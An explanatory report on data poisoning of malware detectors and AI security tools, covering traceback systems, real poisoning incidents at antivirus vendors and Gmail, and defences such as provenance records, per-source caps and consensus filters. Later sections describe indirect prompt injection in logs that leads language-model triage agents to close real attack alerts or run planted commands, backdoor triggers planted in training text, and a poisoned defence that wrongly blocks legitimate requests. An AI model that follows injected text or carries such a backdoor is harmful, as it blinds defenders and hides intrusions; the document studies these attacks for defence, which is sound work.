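Tracing a failure to its source depends on records that ordinary training does not produce. Jia and colleagues store the shared model and the clients' updates from selected training rounds. UTrace records who supplied each training file and stores a compressed gradient for it, along with several model checkpoints and their step sizes. These records let it trace an error even after the suppliers have deleted their data, as privacy law may require.

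Compression greatly reduces the storage needed. For a training set of EMBER's size (600,000 files), ten checkpoints and a network with a million weights, full gradients at four bytes per number would take up 24 terabytes. If the vendor keeps only 512 numbers per gradient, the total is about 12 gigabytes, plus the checkpoints and the data needed for compression. UTrace achieves this kind of reduction by using only the network's last layers and multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the dot products.

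The table shows what a vendor could still establish about a neural network with incomplete records.

| What the vendor kept | What it can still establish |
|---|---|
| The model, its training files and submission logs | Which files probably caused the error and which accounts sent them |
| The model and its training files, but no logs | Which files probably caused the error, but not who sent them |
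| Checkpoints, gradients and suppliers' names, but no files | Which supplier has the highest score, without being able to inspect the files |
| Training files and logs, but not the model version that made the error | Possibly the cause, if a retrained model makes the same error |
| Submission logs only | Who sent which files, but not which ones mattered |

Even a vendor that keeps all its records for a fixed period can lose the record of who sent the data while the backdoored detector is still in service, as in the earlier example where the logs expired.

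### Tracing without gradients

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, study a code-completion model whose developer has kept the training files but no gradients. An attacker places examples in public code repositories, and a model trained on them later suggests insecure code when a trigger is present.

CodeTracer, a system by Gao and colleagues, starts from one reported prompt and the insecure code that the code model suggested. A language model describes the flaw independently of variable names and formatting. CodeTracer then searches the training files for the code most similar to the suggestion, and the language model checks whether each of the closest matches contains the same flaw. In most tests, the training set held 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones. The researchers report consistently high accuracy against ten attacks and few false positives.

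CodeTracer works because the suggested code resembles the training code that led the model to produce it. A malware detector outputs only a verdict, which can't be matched to training files in this way. However, the file it missed may contain a trigger, and a vendor could search the training data for files with the same unusual combination of values. This would work best for triggers made of rare values. The combined triggers that Severi and colleagues designed appear in hundreds or thousands of ordinary programs, which the search would also return.

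Similarity is also weaker evidence of the cause than influence is. CodeTracer checks whether a training file contains the same flaw as the suggested code, but it does not test whether the model would have behaved differently without that file. A programmer who made the same security mistake by accident could therefore be among the suspects.

### From an account to a person

Even an accurate provenance record usually identifies whoever last handled a file, not whoever wrote it. Suppose an attacker sends a program with a trigger to 200 companies, and their security staff upload it to a scanning service. The record will show 200 genuine accounts, none of them the attacker's. If the attacker hides the trigger in a popular code library, as Shapira and colleagues suggested, the poisoned programs will come from developers who don't know it is there.

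An attacker can also take over an account or a machine. Jia and colleagues count hijacked genuine clients as malicious, so a correct result in their experiments may still identify a victim. Shan and colleagues note that someone could break into a server and alter the data after it has passed the vendor's checks. The provenance record might then point to a supplier whose original files were clean. Comparing the stored files with a fingerprint taken on arrival would reveal the change, but not who made it.

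Some attackers may want the investigation to blame the wrong party. If a trigger consists of values that are common in one company's software, that company's genuine programs contain it too, so they may help cause the error and receive high influence scores. Rose and colleagues point out that a malicious user could also submit cases intended to incriminate a particular supplier, and they suggest cryptographic commitments as a safeguard. A commitment fixes a piece of data so that nobody can change it unnoticed. It could help prove that the detector gave the reported verdict, but not that the person who reported it acted in good faith. UTrace and CodeTracer both assume honest reports, so their results do not show how well traceback resists framing.

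Innocent activity can leave the same traces as an attack. Suppose a company releases 200 harmless programs built with a rare installer. Antivirus engines label them correctly, and the detector learns to treat the installer's header values as a sign that a file is harmless. A malware author who happens to use the same installer then escapes detection. This case differs from the clean-label backdoor described earlier only in intent, and the training data and influence scores could look identical. Traceback would correctly find that the company's files caused the error, even though the company did nothing wrong.

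Some errors do not come from particular training items. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a traceback system for language models that answer questions from a collection of documents. A wrong answer reported by a user may come from the model's own faulty knowledge, so the system also checks whether any document caused the error. A malware detector needs a similar check because drift and evasion also cause it to miss files.

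Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. Investigators might find that the same person controlled the uploading accounts and the server used by the ransomware, or that someone had tested the trigger on the vendor's detector before releasing the malware. Even proof that a person wrote the malware would not show that they meant to poison the training data, because developers who test early versions on public scanners can poison it unintentionally.

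Shan and colleagues argue that traceback can deter attackers because investigators need to succeed only once to hold an attacker accountable. Their argument is plausible for a data supplier with a contract and a reputation to lose. An attacker who uses disposable accounts loses little when a vendor traces and blocks one of them, unless investigators also find out who opened it.

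## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

The attacks measured so far took place in experiments. Security companies have described a handful of real cases. In most of these, someone clearly sent misleading data, but nobody published measurements of what a detector learned from it.

| Case | What someone observed | Who reported it | Did a detector demonstrably change? | Did anyone identify the attacker? |
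|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | Harmless programs altered to look like malware | Microsoft | Yes, through wrong signatures, but no retrained model | No |
| Other antivirus companies, about 2009 to 2013 | Similar altered files | The companies and Reuters | Some products raised false alarms | Two former employees accused Kaspersky Lab, which denied it |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Many variants of one ransomware family | McAfee | No | No |
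| Gmail, 2017 to 2018 | Mass reports of spam as "not spam" | Google | No | No |
| AI models in cloud storage, 2023 | Models that outsiders could have altered | Trend Micro | No, the attack was a simulation | There was no attacker |

### The printer installer that Microsoft flagged

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours, but it had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Two Microsoft employees, Jia and Batchelder, traced the error to files that had entered the company's automated systems a day earlier (*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, 2013).

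The slides for Batchelder and Jia's 2013 talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe an attack on Microsoft's antivirus system. Someone inserted fragments of antivirus signatures into about 300 harmless programs and uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, which hides where a connection comes from. Microsoft's system classified the altered programs as disguised malware and automatically wrote signatures for them. At least one signature matched harmless code that genuine programs also contain, so the antivirus software flagged those programs too.

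This is close to the label spoofing that Lan and colleagues presented as a new threat twelve years later. But at Microsoft, automatic signatures caused the damage, and neither account describes a retrained model whose behaviour changed. The case does confirm that a vendor's systems will accept such files from an anonymous sender and act on them, which laboratory studies usually have to assume.

A second series began in late April, with about 2,000 junk files that seemed designed to find weaknesses in how Microsoft's signatures identify a file. One of them nearly caused another false alarm. Batchelder and Jia suspected that the sender was studying the system to make it attack a chosen program later. They searched the previous three months for signs that this had already happened, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also checked for forged telemetry from the roughly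 one in 100,000 machines that connect through Tor, and found none. That search would have missed a sender who didn't use Tor.

Other vendors also flagged the files and passed them on. In August, two of them appeared in the test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A product that correctly ignored those files could have lost marks for missing malware, so the test would have rewarded vendors for copying one another's mistakes.

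### The accusations against Kaspersky

iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a reprint of a Reuters report from August 2015, gives the only detailed accusation against a particular party. Two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company in Moscow, claimed that it had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said its engineers inserted bad code into common programs and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal. According to them, the co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his product.

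Kaspersky Lab had publicly complained about copying. In 2010 it presented an experiment in which it told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. In its response to Reuters, Kaspersky Lab (2015) described this as a one-time test with 20 harmless files, and said it had made the test public and shared it with the media. Both numbers could be right if the company flagged only half of the files. It called the claims of a secret campaign "meritless and simply false" and said it had also been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal that led it to misclassify software from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

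Rivals confirmed that they had received such files but did not confirm who had sent them. A former technology chief at AVG described waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, until early 2013. The waves stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine. Avast found a large range of altered network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Microsoft, AVG and Avast declined to comment on whether Kaspersky was responsible.

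Two weeks later, Reuters described emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to write about "rubbing out" a competitor, AVG. Daily Sabah (2015), which carried the story, noted that the emails do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine.

The case against Kaspersky therefore rests on two anonymous witnesses, who would not describe any specific attack in detail, and on emails of disputed origin. Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer files. Boris Sharov, who ran the competing Russian company Dr.Web, also doubted the accusation in an interview with KrebsOnSecurity (2015). He said Dr.Web had run a similar test, sending slightly altered files to a testing laboratory and explaining that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later.

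The evidence that antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts is much stronger than the evidence of sabotage. Two companies tested this copying separately and found that one vendor's wrong verdict could spread to many others in about a week. When a pipeline counts votes from antivirus engines, ten detections may therefore be one company's mistake copied by nine others. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept each other's verdicts.

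### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry AML.CS0002, "VirusTotal Poisoning", is often the first example of real poisoning that readers find. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to a malware-sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, which suggests that they came from a single original program. The researchers concluded that someone had produced the variants with metame, a public tool that rewrites a program's code. Some variants would not run, but several vendors still classified them as the ransomware.

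The entry also states that the variants "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. It names no such model and gives no detection or false alarm rates from before or after the uploads. The July 2026 edition of the catalogue still has no measurements. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and cites no published report. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database, repeats MITRE's description and credits the same McAfee team, so it doesn't confirm the case independently.

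Even the direction of any effect is uncertain. The working variants were ransomware that vendors labelled correctly, and training on them could have helped a detector recognise other rewritten versions. The broken variants could do no harm, so labelling them malicious was arguably wrong, but they still resembled working ransomware. A detector trained on them might have raised more false alarms on damaged files, or might not have changed noticeably.

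The intention is equally unclear. A malware author checking whether rewritten code evades the scanners would leave the same traces, and so would a student trying out metame. The record shows that someone put unusual files where vendors collect training data, which is the first step of a poisoning attack. It is unknown whether anyone intended the later steps or whether they happened.

The catalogue's other poisoning incident from its early years had a visible effect on a chatbot, not a detector. In 2016, users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations, to produce abusive messages. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. MITRE attributes the attack to users of the forum 4chan. Tay also had a command that made it repeat whatever a user wrote, so some of the abuse required no learning.

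### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups try to skew Gmail's spam classifier by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

This is the clearest public statement that attackers deliberately target the training data of a working detector. It comes from someone at the company that runs the detector and describes repeated attempts with an obvious motive.

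However, Bursztein describes the episodes only as attempts. He does not name the groups or report whether any attempt changed the classifier, how much extra spam reached users, or how many accounts took part. He also doesn't say whether Google discarded the reports before training or noticed them only after the filter got worse.

### A simulated attack on models in the cloud

In 2025, the security company Trend Micro announced that MITRE had accepted its case study AML.CS0028, which Trend Micro described as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack". MITRE classifies the case as an exercise and lists Trend Micro's own researchers as the actor.

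The underlying research, Oliveira and Fiser's *Silent Sabotage*, concerns container registries, which are online stores for packaged software. They found 8,817 private registries that anyone on the internet could open without a password. About 70% appeared to let outsiders replace the contents. Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from the servers' responses and did not upload anything, but another researcher had placed harmless packages in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries. The packages Oliveira and Fiser examined contained 1,453 different AI models.

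Oliveira and Fiser then simulated an attack in their own mock-up, in which an intruder downloads a package, changes the numbers inside the model and puts it back. They write that they spotted the real-world weaknesses before attackers had exploited them, so the only poisoning was simulated.

The simulated attacker also never alters training data, so in NIST's terms this is model poisoning. A vendor that kept its malware detector in an open registry would be at risk, but the case is not evidence about whether someone who only uploads files can mislead a detector through retraining.

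Of the catalogue's case studies numbered 1 to 28, MITRE labels 21 as exercises, like this one, and seven as incidents. Two that it added in July 2026 are also exercises, one on ChatGPT and the other on a coding assistant built on Claude. Both show how an attacker could extract private data, not how to corrupt what a detector learns.

### Rare, or unseen?

The list may be this short because attackers seldom bother with poisoning when evasion is easier. Bursztein describes black-market services that test malware against every antivirus product, and others that disguise it automatically and come with a warranty. A customer learns at once whether the disguise works, while someone who poisons training data has to wait for the vendor to retrain and may never find out whether the files got into the training set. If the two former Kaspersky employees told the truth, even causing false alarms took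 researchers weeks or months per project.

MITRE's incidents offer a little more support. Two of the seven are evasion attacks in which people fooled face recognition, making $77 million in one case and at least $3.4 million in the other. None of the poisoning attacks described here is known to have made a profit.

The Gmail attempts count against this explanation, at least for spam. Spammers can also evade filters, and Bursztein describes one who did so with an invisible attachment full of reputable domain names. Yet some groups also kept trying to skew the classifier, probably because a spammer who already controls thousands of accounts can cast false votes with little extra effort. Poisoning a malware detector usually takes more preparation, although the laboratory attacks needed only 30 to 100 files, so the number of files may not be the obstacle.

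The other explanation is that attacks happen without anyone noticing or reporting them. The evidence that attacks go unreported is fairly strong. AVG received bad samples from about 2009, and Kaspersky says it was hit in 2012. But leading vendors discussed the problem at a private meeting in October 2013, and much of what is publicly known came from a news report two years later. At Microsoft, Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the weakness. McAfee's observation is recorded in just a few sentences in a catalogue, and Google's in a short passage in a blog post.

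The evidence for attacks that nobody notices is indirect. Microsoft discovered the altered files because customers called about their printers. If the same files had taught a detector to ignore one piece of malware, nobody would have had a reason to call. The antivirus cases that became public all involved harmless files that products flagged or malware that they recognised. None involved malware that a poisoned detector let through, which could mean that such attacks went undetected or that they never took place. Even false alarms can be hard to interpret, since security executives told Reuters that false alarms have many causes and that companies often catch them after only a few customers are affected.

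There is therefore evidence that poisoning attacks that cause false alarms are underreported, and that attackers regularly try to poison spam filters. It remains unknown how often anyone has tried to make a malware detector miss malware by poisoning its training data. More incident reports like the existing ones would not answer this, because they start from damage that someone noticed. Vendors would have to apply version comparisons and traceback to malware that their detectors missed. Microsoft came closest with a three-month search in 2013, but it was looking for false alarms.

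## What changes when a language model reads the logs?

Security teams increasingly pass alerts, and the logs behind them, to a language model. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, describe three common tasks for the model: sorting alerts into harmless and malicious, summarising incidents, and recommending responses. Some systems also investigate. The agents tested in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) start from a single alert and search the organisation's log system for evidence before they decide. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports less research on the response stage than on the other stages of an incident.

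Using a language model to review alerts is attractive because analysts can read only a limited number a day. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. In one test, about 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 warnings, which other software combined into 85 alerts for a language model to review. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three. But it also closed every alert for some of the 39 attacks the earlier stages had detected, 12 in one version and 17 in another, even though nobody was trying to mislead it.

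### Text that outsiders wrote

Logs record much of what a visitor sends, such as the username they tried or the name of the file they requested. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that cloud providers copy such text into their logs word for word. A conventional detector turns this text into numbers, but a language model reads it as text, in the same input as its own instructions, and may treat part of it as an instruction. Exploiting this is called indirect prompt injection, and an attacker only needs to be able to send something that gets logged.

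Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that writes incident reports about activity in a decoy storage area set up only to attract intruders. A decoy increases the exposure because an intruder who can write to it can leave text for the defender's model to read. The researchers specify a protection but say their prototype lacks it, and they did not test injection.

Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial logs, added four kinds of misleading text to the malicious ones, and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They tested every combination of the four kinds of text, three tasks and four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions with 120 malicious logs each. The table gives the average share of malicious logs for which the text misled the model. The strongest defence marked log fields as untrusted and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

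| Task | No defence | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting logs | 21% | 12% |
| Summarising | 38% | 16% |
| Recommending a response | 21% | 8% |
| All tasks | 26.6% | 11.8% |

These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Two of the four kinds of text hardly ever worked, while another corrupted 96% of undefended summaries. Corrupted summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down, and rarely described the event outright as harmless. Checking only for wrong verdicts would therefore have missed most of these failures.

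Results also differ greatly between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs and could issue commands, which the test software intercepted. Each model was tested five times on each of 32 misleading texts. In 86.2% of trials, the first dangerous command Llama 3.3 70B issued was the one planted in the log. That was the highest rate, and the lowest was 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30% and no other model's rate exceeded 2%.

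The planted text sometimes influenced a model even when the model refused the planted command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, but none when the logs were harmless. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so attackers did not cause all of its dangerous commands.

Tests with fixed texts may understate the risk, because a real attacker can revise the text. In Canale's simulation, fixed instructions changed almost no verdicts. Canale then let another model write the misleading text, see the verdict and try again. The smaller of two Gemini models had already closed 19 of 46 attacks without misleading text, and within eight attempts the attacker got it to close 15 of the other 27. The larger model had already closed four of 28, and the attacker got it to close four more on the first attempt but none in three further attempts. The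 successful texts were plausible explanations for the activity rather than commands. Telling a model to treat log fields as data gives little protection against such texts, because a false statement is still data.

This attacker saw every verdict, which an outsider usually can't do. The outcome also depends on how much the model is allowed to decide alone. In a fuller version of Canale's system, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so only 25 of 127 detected attacks depended on the model, and it lost none of them. In three further simulated runs, it lost four attacks.

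### From a wrong verdict to lasting bias

Unlike data poisoning, an instruction hidden in a log leaves the model's weights unchanged. It affects the model only while the model is reading it, so the model judges the next alert as usual. The instruction can still have a lasting effect if another part of the system stores the model's wrong answer and reuses it.

| What the system stores | What it affects later | What the studies described here have tested |
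|---|---|---|
| A wrong verdict, as a training label | The next detector | Each half of the route, but not the whole |
| A false summary or lesson, in memory or a retrieval store | Answers that draw on it | Similar failures in AI agents with other jobs |
| False records of which responses worked | Later recommendations | Nothing, only examples |

Suppose a pipeline records every alert that the model closes as benign. If hidden text makes the model close an alert about a real attack, the next detector trains on that attack labeled as benign. This is label spoofing with a language model in place of the antivirus engines.

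How much damage such labels do depends partly on what the training rewards. Canale trained a small triage model by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns points for its answers. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict and 0.5 for sending a real attack to an analyst. It lost 1 for closing a real attack and 0.5 for calling a false alarm malicious. If an alert is a real attack with probability p, the average scores are

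close: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

send to an analyst: 0.5p

call malicious: p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5.

Closing an alert scores best whenever p, the probability that it is a real attack, is below 0.4. If half the alerts of some type are real attacks, closing one scores 0 on average and either other answer scores 0.25, so the model should learn not to close them. But if 30% of those attacks entered the training data labelled benign, p would appear to be 0.35. Closing would then score 0.30 and sending the alert to an analyst would score 0.175, so the next model would learn to close every alert of that type, including the 70% of attacks that the previous one had recognised.

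That example is hypothetical, since the labels in Canale's experiment were correct. Even so, this kind of training raised the share of alerts the model wrongly closed for attack types it had not seen before, from 36% to between 43% and 86% over six runs. Canale suggests the scoring rule may be the cause but could not test this directly. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced wrongful closures to 13%. A rise in missed attacks after retraining is therefore not by itself a sign of poisoning.

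*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tests the second half of this route, in which wrong labels bias the next model. Two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, were fine-tuned on about 1,000 artificial alerts. Roughly one in eleven was a malicious alert from a user named Alice, mislabeled as benign. Both models then classified every malicious alert from Alice as benign. When trained on clean data, Llama misclassified 20% of these alerts and Qwen 71%.

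Both poisoned models still scored 82.7% on ordinary alerts, but a model that called every alert benign would score about the same, because about 85% of those alerts were benign. The score is therefore weak evidence for Karlsen and Eilertsen's interpretation that the poisoning left a hidden blind spot in an otherwise useful model. The untrained Qwen model's results support the possibility that the poisoned models called everything benign. It scored 17.3% and never called one of Alice's alerts benign, which is consistent with calling every alert malicious if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious. In that case, calling every alert benign would score exactly 82.7%. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, which would settle the question. They also wrote the wrong labels themselves, so no deceived model was involved.

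### Memories and lessons

Some systems keep past incidents in a memory or retrieval store and fetch the most relevant ones for each new case. A false summary in that store can influence later answers without any retraining. Such summaries also arise without an attacker. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites earlier research which found that fully automatic incident summaries often omit key details and introduce factual errors, while summaries made with human involvement are more reliable.

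Stored text can stay in use for a long time. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces one planted instruction that an agent saved in its first session and that the memory system still supplied before the twentieth. In another example, the search did not return the poisoned record, but a harmless fact linked to it brought the record in. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a system distils a poisoned record into a general lesson, the lesson may rank higher in later searches and appear more authoritative. Deleting the original record might then leave the lesson in place. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts failed corrections and deletions among the main ways agent memory goes wrong.

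The experiment closest to a security system tested SED, a defence that monitors an AI agent, learns a rule from each attack it detects, and applies the rule later. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, placed it in a simulated workplace chat. A hidden instruction led the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but the rule it wrote was too broad and also blocked legitimate requests to add people. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 such requests over ten repetitions. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36%), and in a second batch of ten repetitions it completed 52%. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED still blocked the original attack every time.

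The attack therefore made the defence too strict, not too lenient. Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of weakening the defence, and all failed. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, did not follow the hidden instruction, so SED had nothing to learn from. However, SED sometimes misclassified legitimate behaviour as an attack and wrote restrictive rules when there was no attacker. The equivalent in a security team would be a system that blocks ordinary administrators. The experiment provides no evidence that a false memory can make a triage model miss intrusions.

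### False records of success

A system that recommends responses might learn from how well earlier ones worked. Suppose isolating a computer resolved 80 of 100 incidents and resetting a password resolved 60 of 100. If an outsider then causes 150 minor incidents that stop after a password reset, resets will have resolved 210 of 250, or 84%. The system begins to recommend resets over isolation, which could be the wrong choice for a serious intrusion.

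*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a coding assistant. A hypothetical attacker falsely reports that secure software libraries failed and that a malicious one worked, and the assistant then recommends the malicious one. The paper argues for better monitoring and does not test the attack. Its other examples include false memories and ratings from fake users.

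### The 250-document study

An attacker could also poison the language model directly, by planting documents in the text it learns from. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much data that might take in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

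Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did so reliably with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger training sets did not weaken the attack as they would if its success depended on the poisoned share of the text.

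The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included examples in which the model complied when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of those examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

If malware detectors behaved the same way, the roughly 100 apps that sufficed in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiment would also suffice in a training set of ten million, instead of the 10,000 estimated earlier. But the result may not carry over. A trigger phrase can be one that almost never occurs in clean text, whereas many ordinary files share part of a malware trigger made of common values, and training on those files can counteract the poison. The 250-document experiment also planted one of the simplest possible behaviours. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it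 is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. An attacker faces another obstacle with a security model, because someone who writes text into a company's logs supplies only the input and would have to deceive whoever or whatever assigns the label. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker supplied both the request and the answer the model should learn.

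*ToxScreen* (2026) extends backdoor research to larger models, with a collection of about 800 backdoored language models that have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. One of the four planted behaviours is misclassification in safety decisions, which is closer to a detector's job than producing gibberish. But the collection was built to test whether defenders can recover a trigger, not to find the smallest number of documents needed to plant one. Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment used security models, but the poison made up about 9% of a small training set, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred bad examples would be enough among the millions of alerts that a large security company might collect.

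## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

A vendor can't protect a malware detector by training it only on data from trusted sources, because new malware comes from attackers. *AI Data Security* (NSA and partners, 2025) advises organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible, but a security vendor has to accept files from strangers and limit how much those files can affect the detector. Every such limit also removes or delays some of the new files the detector needs to learn from.

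### Before a file enters the training set

NSA recommends a signed provenance database that lets staff add entries but reveals any change to old ones. The vendor also signs the data on arrival, checks the signature before each training run, and stops the run if the check fails. These checks detect changes made to files after the vendor receives them, but not files that were poisoned before they arrived, because the vendor signs those too.

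Provenance records are mainly useful after an error is found, when investigators trace it to its source. In the earlier example, the logs expired before the files did. If the vendor had kept both for the same length of time, it could have traced the backdoor for as long as the backdoor was active. Logs take up little space compared with programs, so the main drawback is probably that the vendor holds information about uploaders for longer, which reduces their privacy.

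Limiting each source's share of the training data makes poisoning harder because an attacker needs to control more sources. Bursztein advises vendors to cap the number of examples each user can contribute, or to give each further report from the same user less weight. If a user's nth report counts as 1/n of a vote, 1,000 reports from one account count as only about 7.5 votes, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts can still cast 1,000 votes by sending one report from each.

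A cap helps more against attacks that need more poison. With a training set of a million files and a limit of 100 per account, the single-file attack by Shapira and colleagues (7.5% poison) would take 750 accounts. Jigsaw Puzzle, at 0.1%, would take ten, and the backdoor by Tian and colleagues, at 0.005%, would take one. Bursztein notes that limits per account and IP address encourage attackers to create fake accounts and hijack real computers, and that both accounts and addresses are for sale. A cap's effect is more predictable for anomaly detectors, because in Kloft and Laskov's model the attacker's share of the traffic limits how far the centre can move.

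Quarantine means holding new data for a while before training on it. The NSA recommends it for collections such as Wikipedia, where someone can insert false text just before a scheduled copy, so that the copy includes it before editors remove it. According to an analysis the agency cites, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Freezing edits until reviewers have checked them prevents attackers from timing edits this way.

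In malware detection, waiting before training on a file helps because the file can be scanned again later. If antivirus companies have corrected a wrong verdict by then, the vendor trains on the right label. Waiting doesn't expose a clean-label backdoor, because that attack doesn't rely on a wrong verdict. Even for label spoofing the benefit is uncertain, because Bi-Iocane did not test later scans.

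### When several models must agree

Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter made of three tree models. One classifies a file by its byte counts, another by its text strings and libraries, and the third by its structure. The vendor adds a file to the training set only if all three models give it the same label. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of the clean data.

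The structural model alone caught 94.2% of the poison. The byte model caught 25.0% and the string model 18.4%, and adding both to the structural model raised the total by only 1.4 percentage points. These two models also made more mistakes on ordinary files, misjudging 11.6% and 9.2% of a test set compared with 5.7% for the structural model, so they probably caused much of the loss of clean data.

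At that 15.5% loss rate, a feed of 10,000 clean files a day would produce 1,550 disputed files, about 19 times as many as analysts can review at 80 a day. If the vendor discards them instead, it probably loses the most informative files. Models trained on older data are most likely to disagree about programs unlike any they have seen, and those programs help a detector keep up with concept drift. The team describes no split by date, so the filter may have been tested on files of the same age as those it had learned from. It could reject a larger share of newer files. The team also doesn't report how well a detector performs after training on the filtered feed.

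Adding two imported functions per file was the smallest change in this experiment and did the most damage, but the paper doesn't report what share of those files the filter caught. It describes added imports in general as easy for the filter to detect, and reports that files with added sections needed a second check more often.

A filter like this could work well against label spoofing. Bi-Iocane changes only a few bytes in every million, so models trained on clean data should still detect the altered malware. Clean-label backdoors are harder to stop because the poisoned files really are harmless, and the models would correctly classify them that way. An exception is an attack such as RAMP, which makes harmless files look malicious. The filter might then reject the poisoned files, but it would also reject genuine programs that resemble malware, and a detector needs to train on those programs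 to avoid false alarms.

### Telling new files from poisoned ones

A better filter would remove poison without removing novelty. Yudin and colleagues try to do this by adding random noise to a file's features and watching how much the model's malware score changes. If the model passes a file only because of a trigger, noise that damages the trigger should change the score sharply. They expect smaller changes for files affected by concept drift, and the smallest for familiar files. The measure is

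change = |average score with noise − original score| / |original score| × 100%.

With invented numbers, a triggered file's score might go from −4 to −1 (a 75% change), a drifting file's from −4 to −3 (25%), and a familiar file's from −4 to −3.8 (5%). The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the trigger but not so strong that it changes every file's score. The team tested the method on network and Android data and calls its results preliminary. A harmless program carrying the trigger may be harder to find than triggered malware, because its other features also lead the model to classify it as benign.

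*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that groups samples that lie close together on a chosen subset of features, then repeatedly scores the groups and isolates the suspicious ones. The paper reports that, in tests on network traffic and malware with both boosted trees and neural networks, the defence mitigated clean-label attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. Searching only some features makes sense given the earlier results with Isolation Forest.

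Any filter needs a reference that the attacker can't shift. Lecture slides from UC3M, a university in Madrid, describe outlier detectors built on trusted, hand-checked data. This avoids the weakness that the frog-boiling attack exploited. But the trusted data becomes outdated, and the filter will then flag genuine changes in the data as poison.

### Rejecting files that harm the model

A vendor can also judge each file by its effect on training. Nelson and colleagues proposed such a defence for spam filters, called reject on negative impact (RONI). The defender trains one small model with the new item and one without it, tests both on items with trusted labels, and rejects the new item if it makes the results clearly worse.

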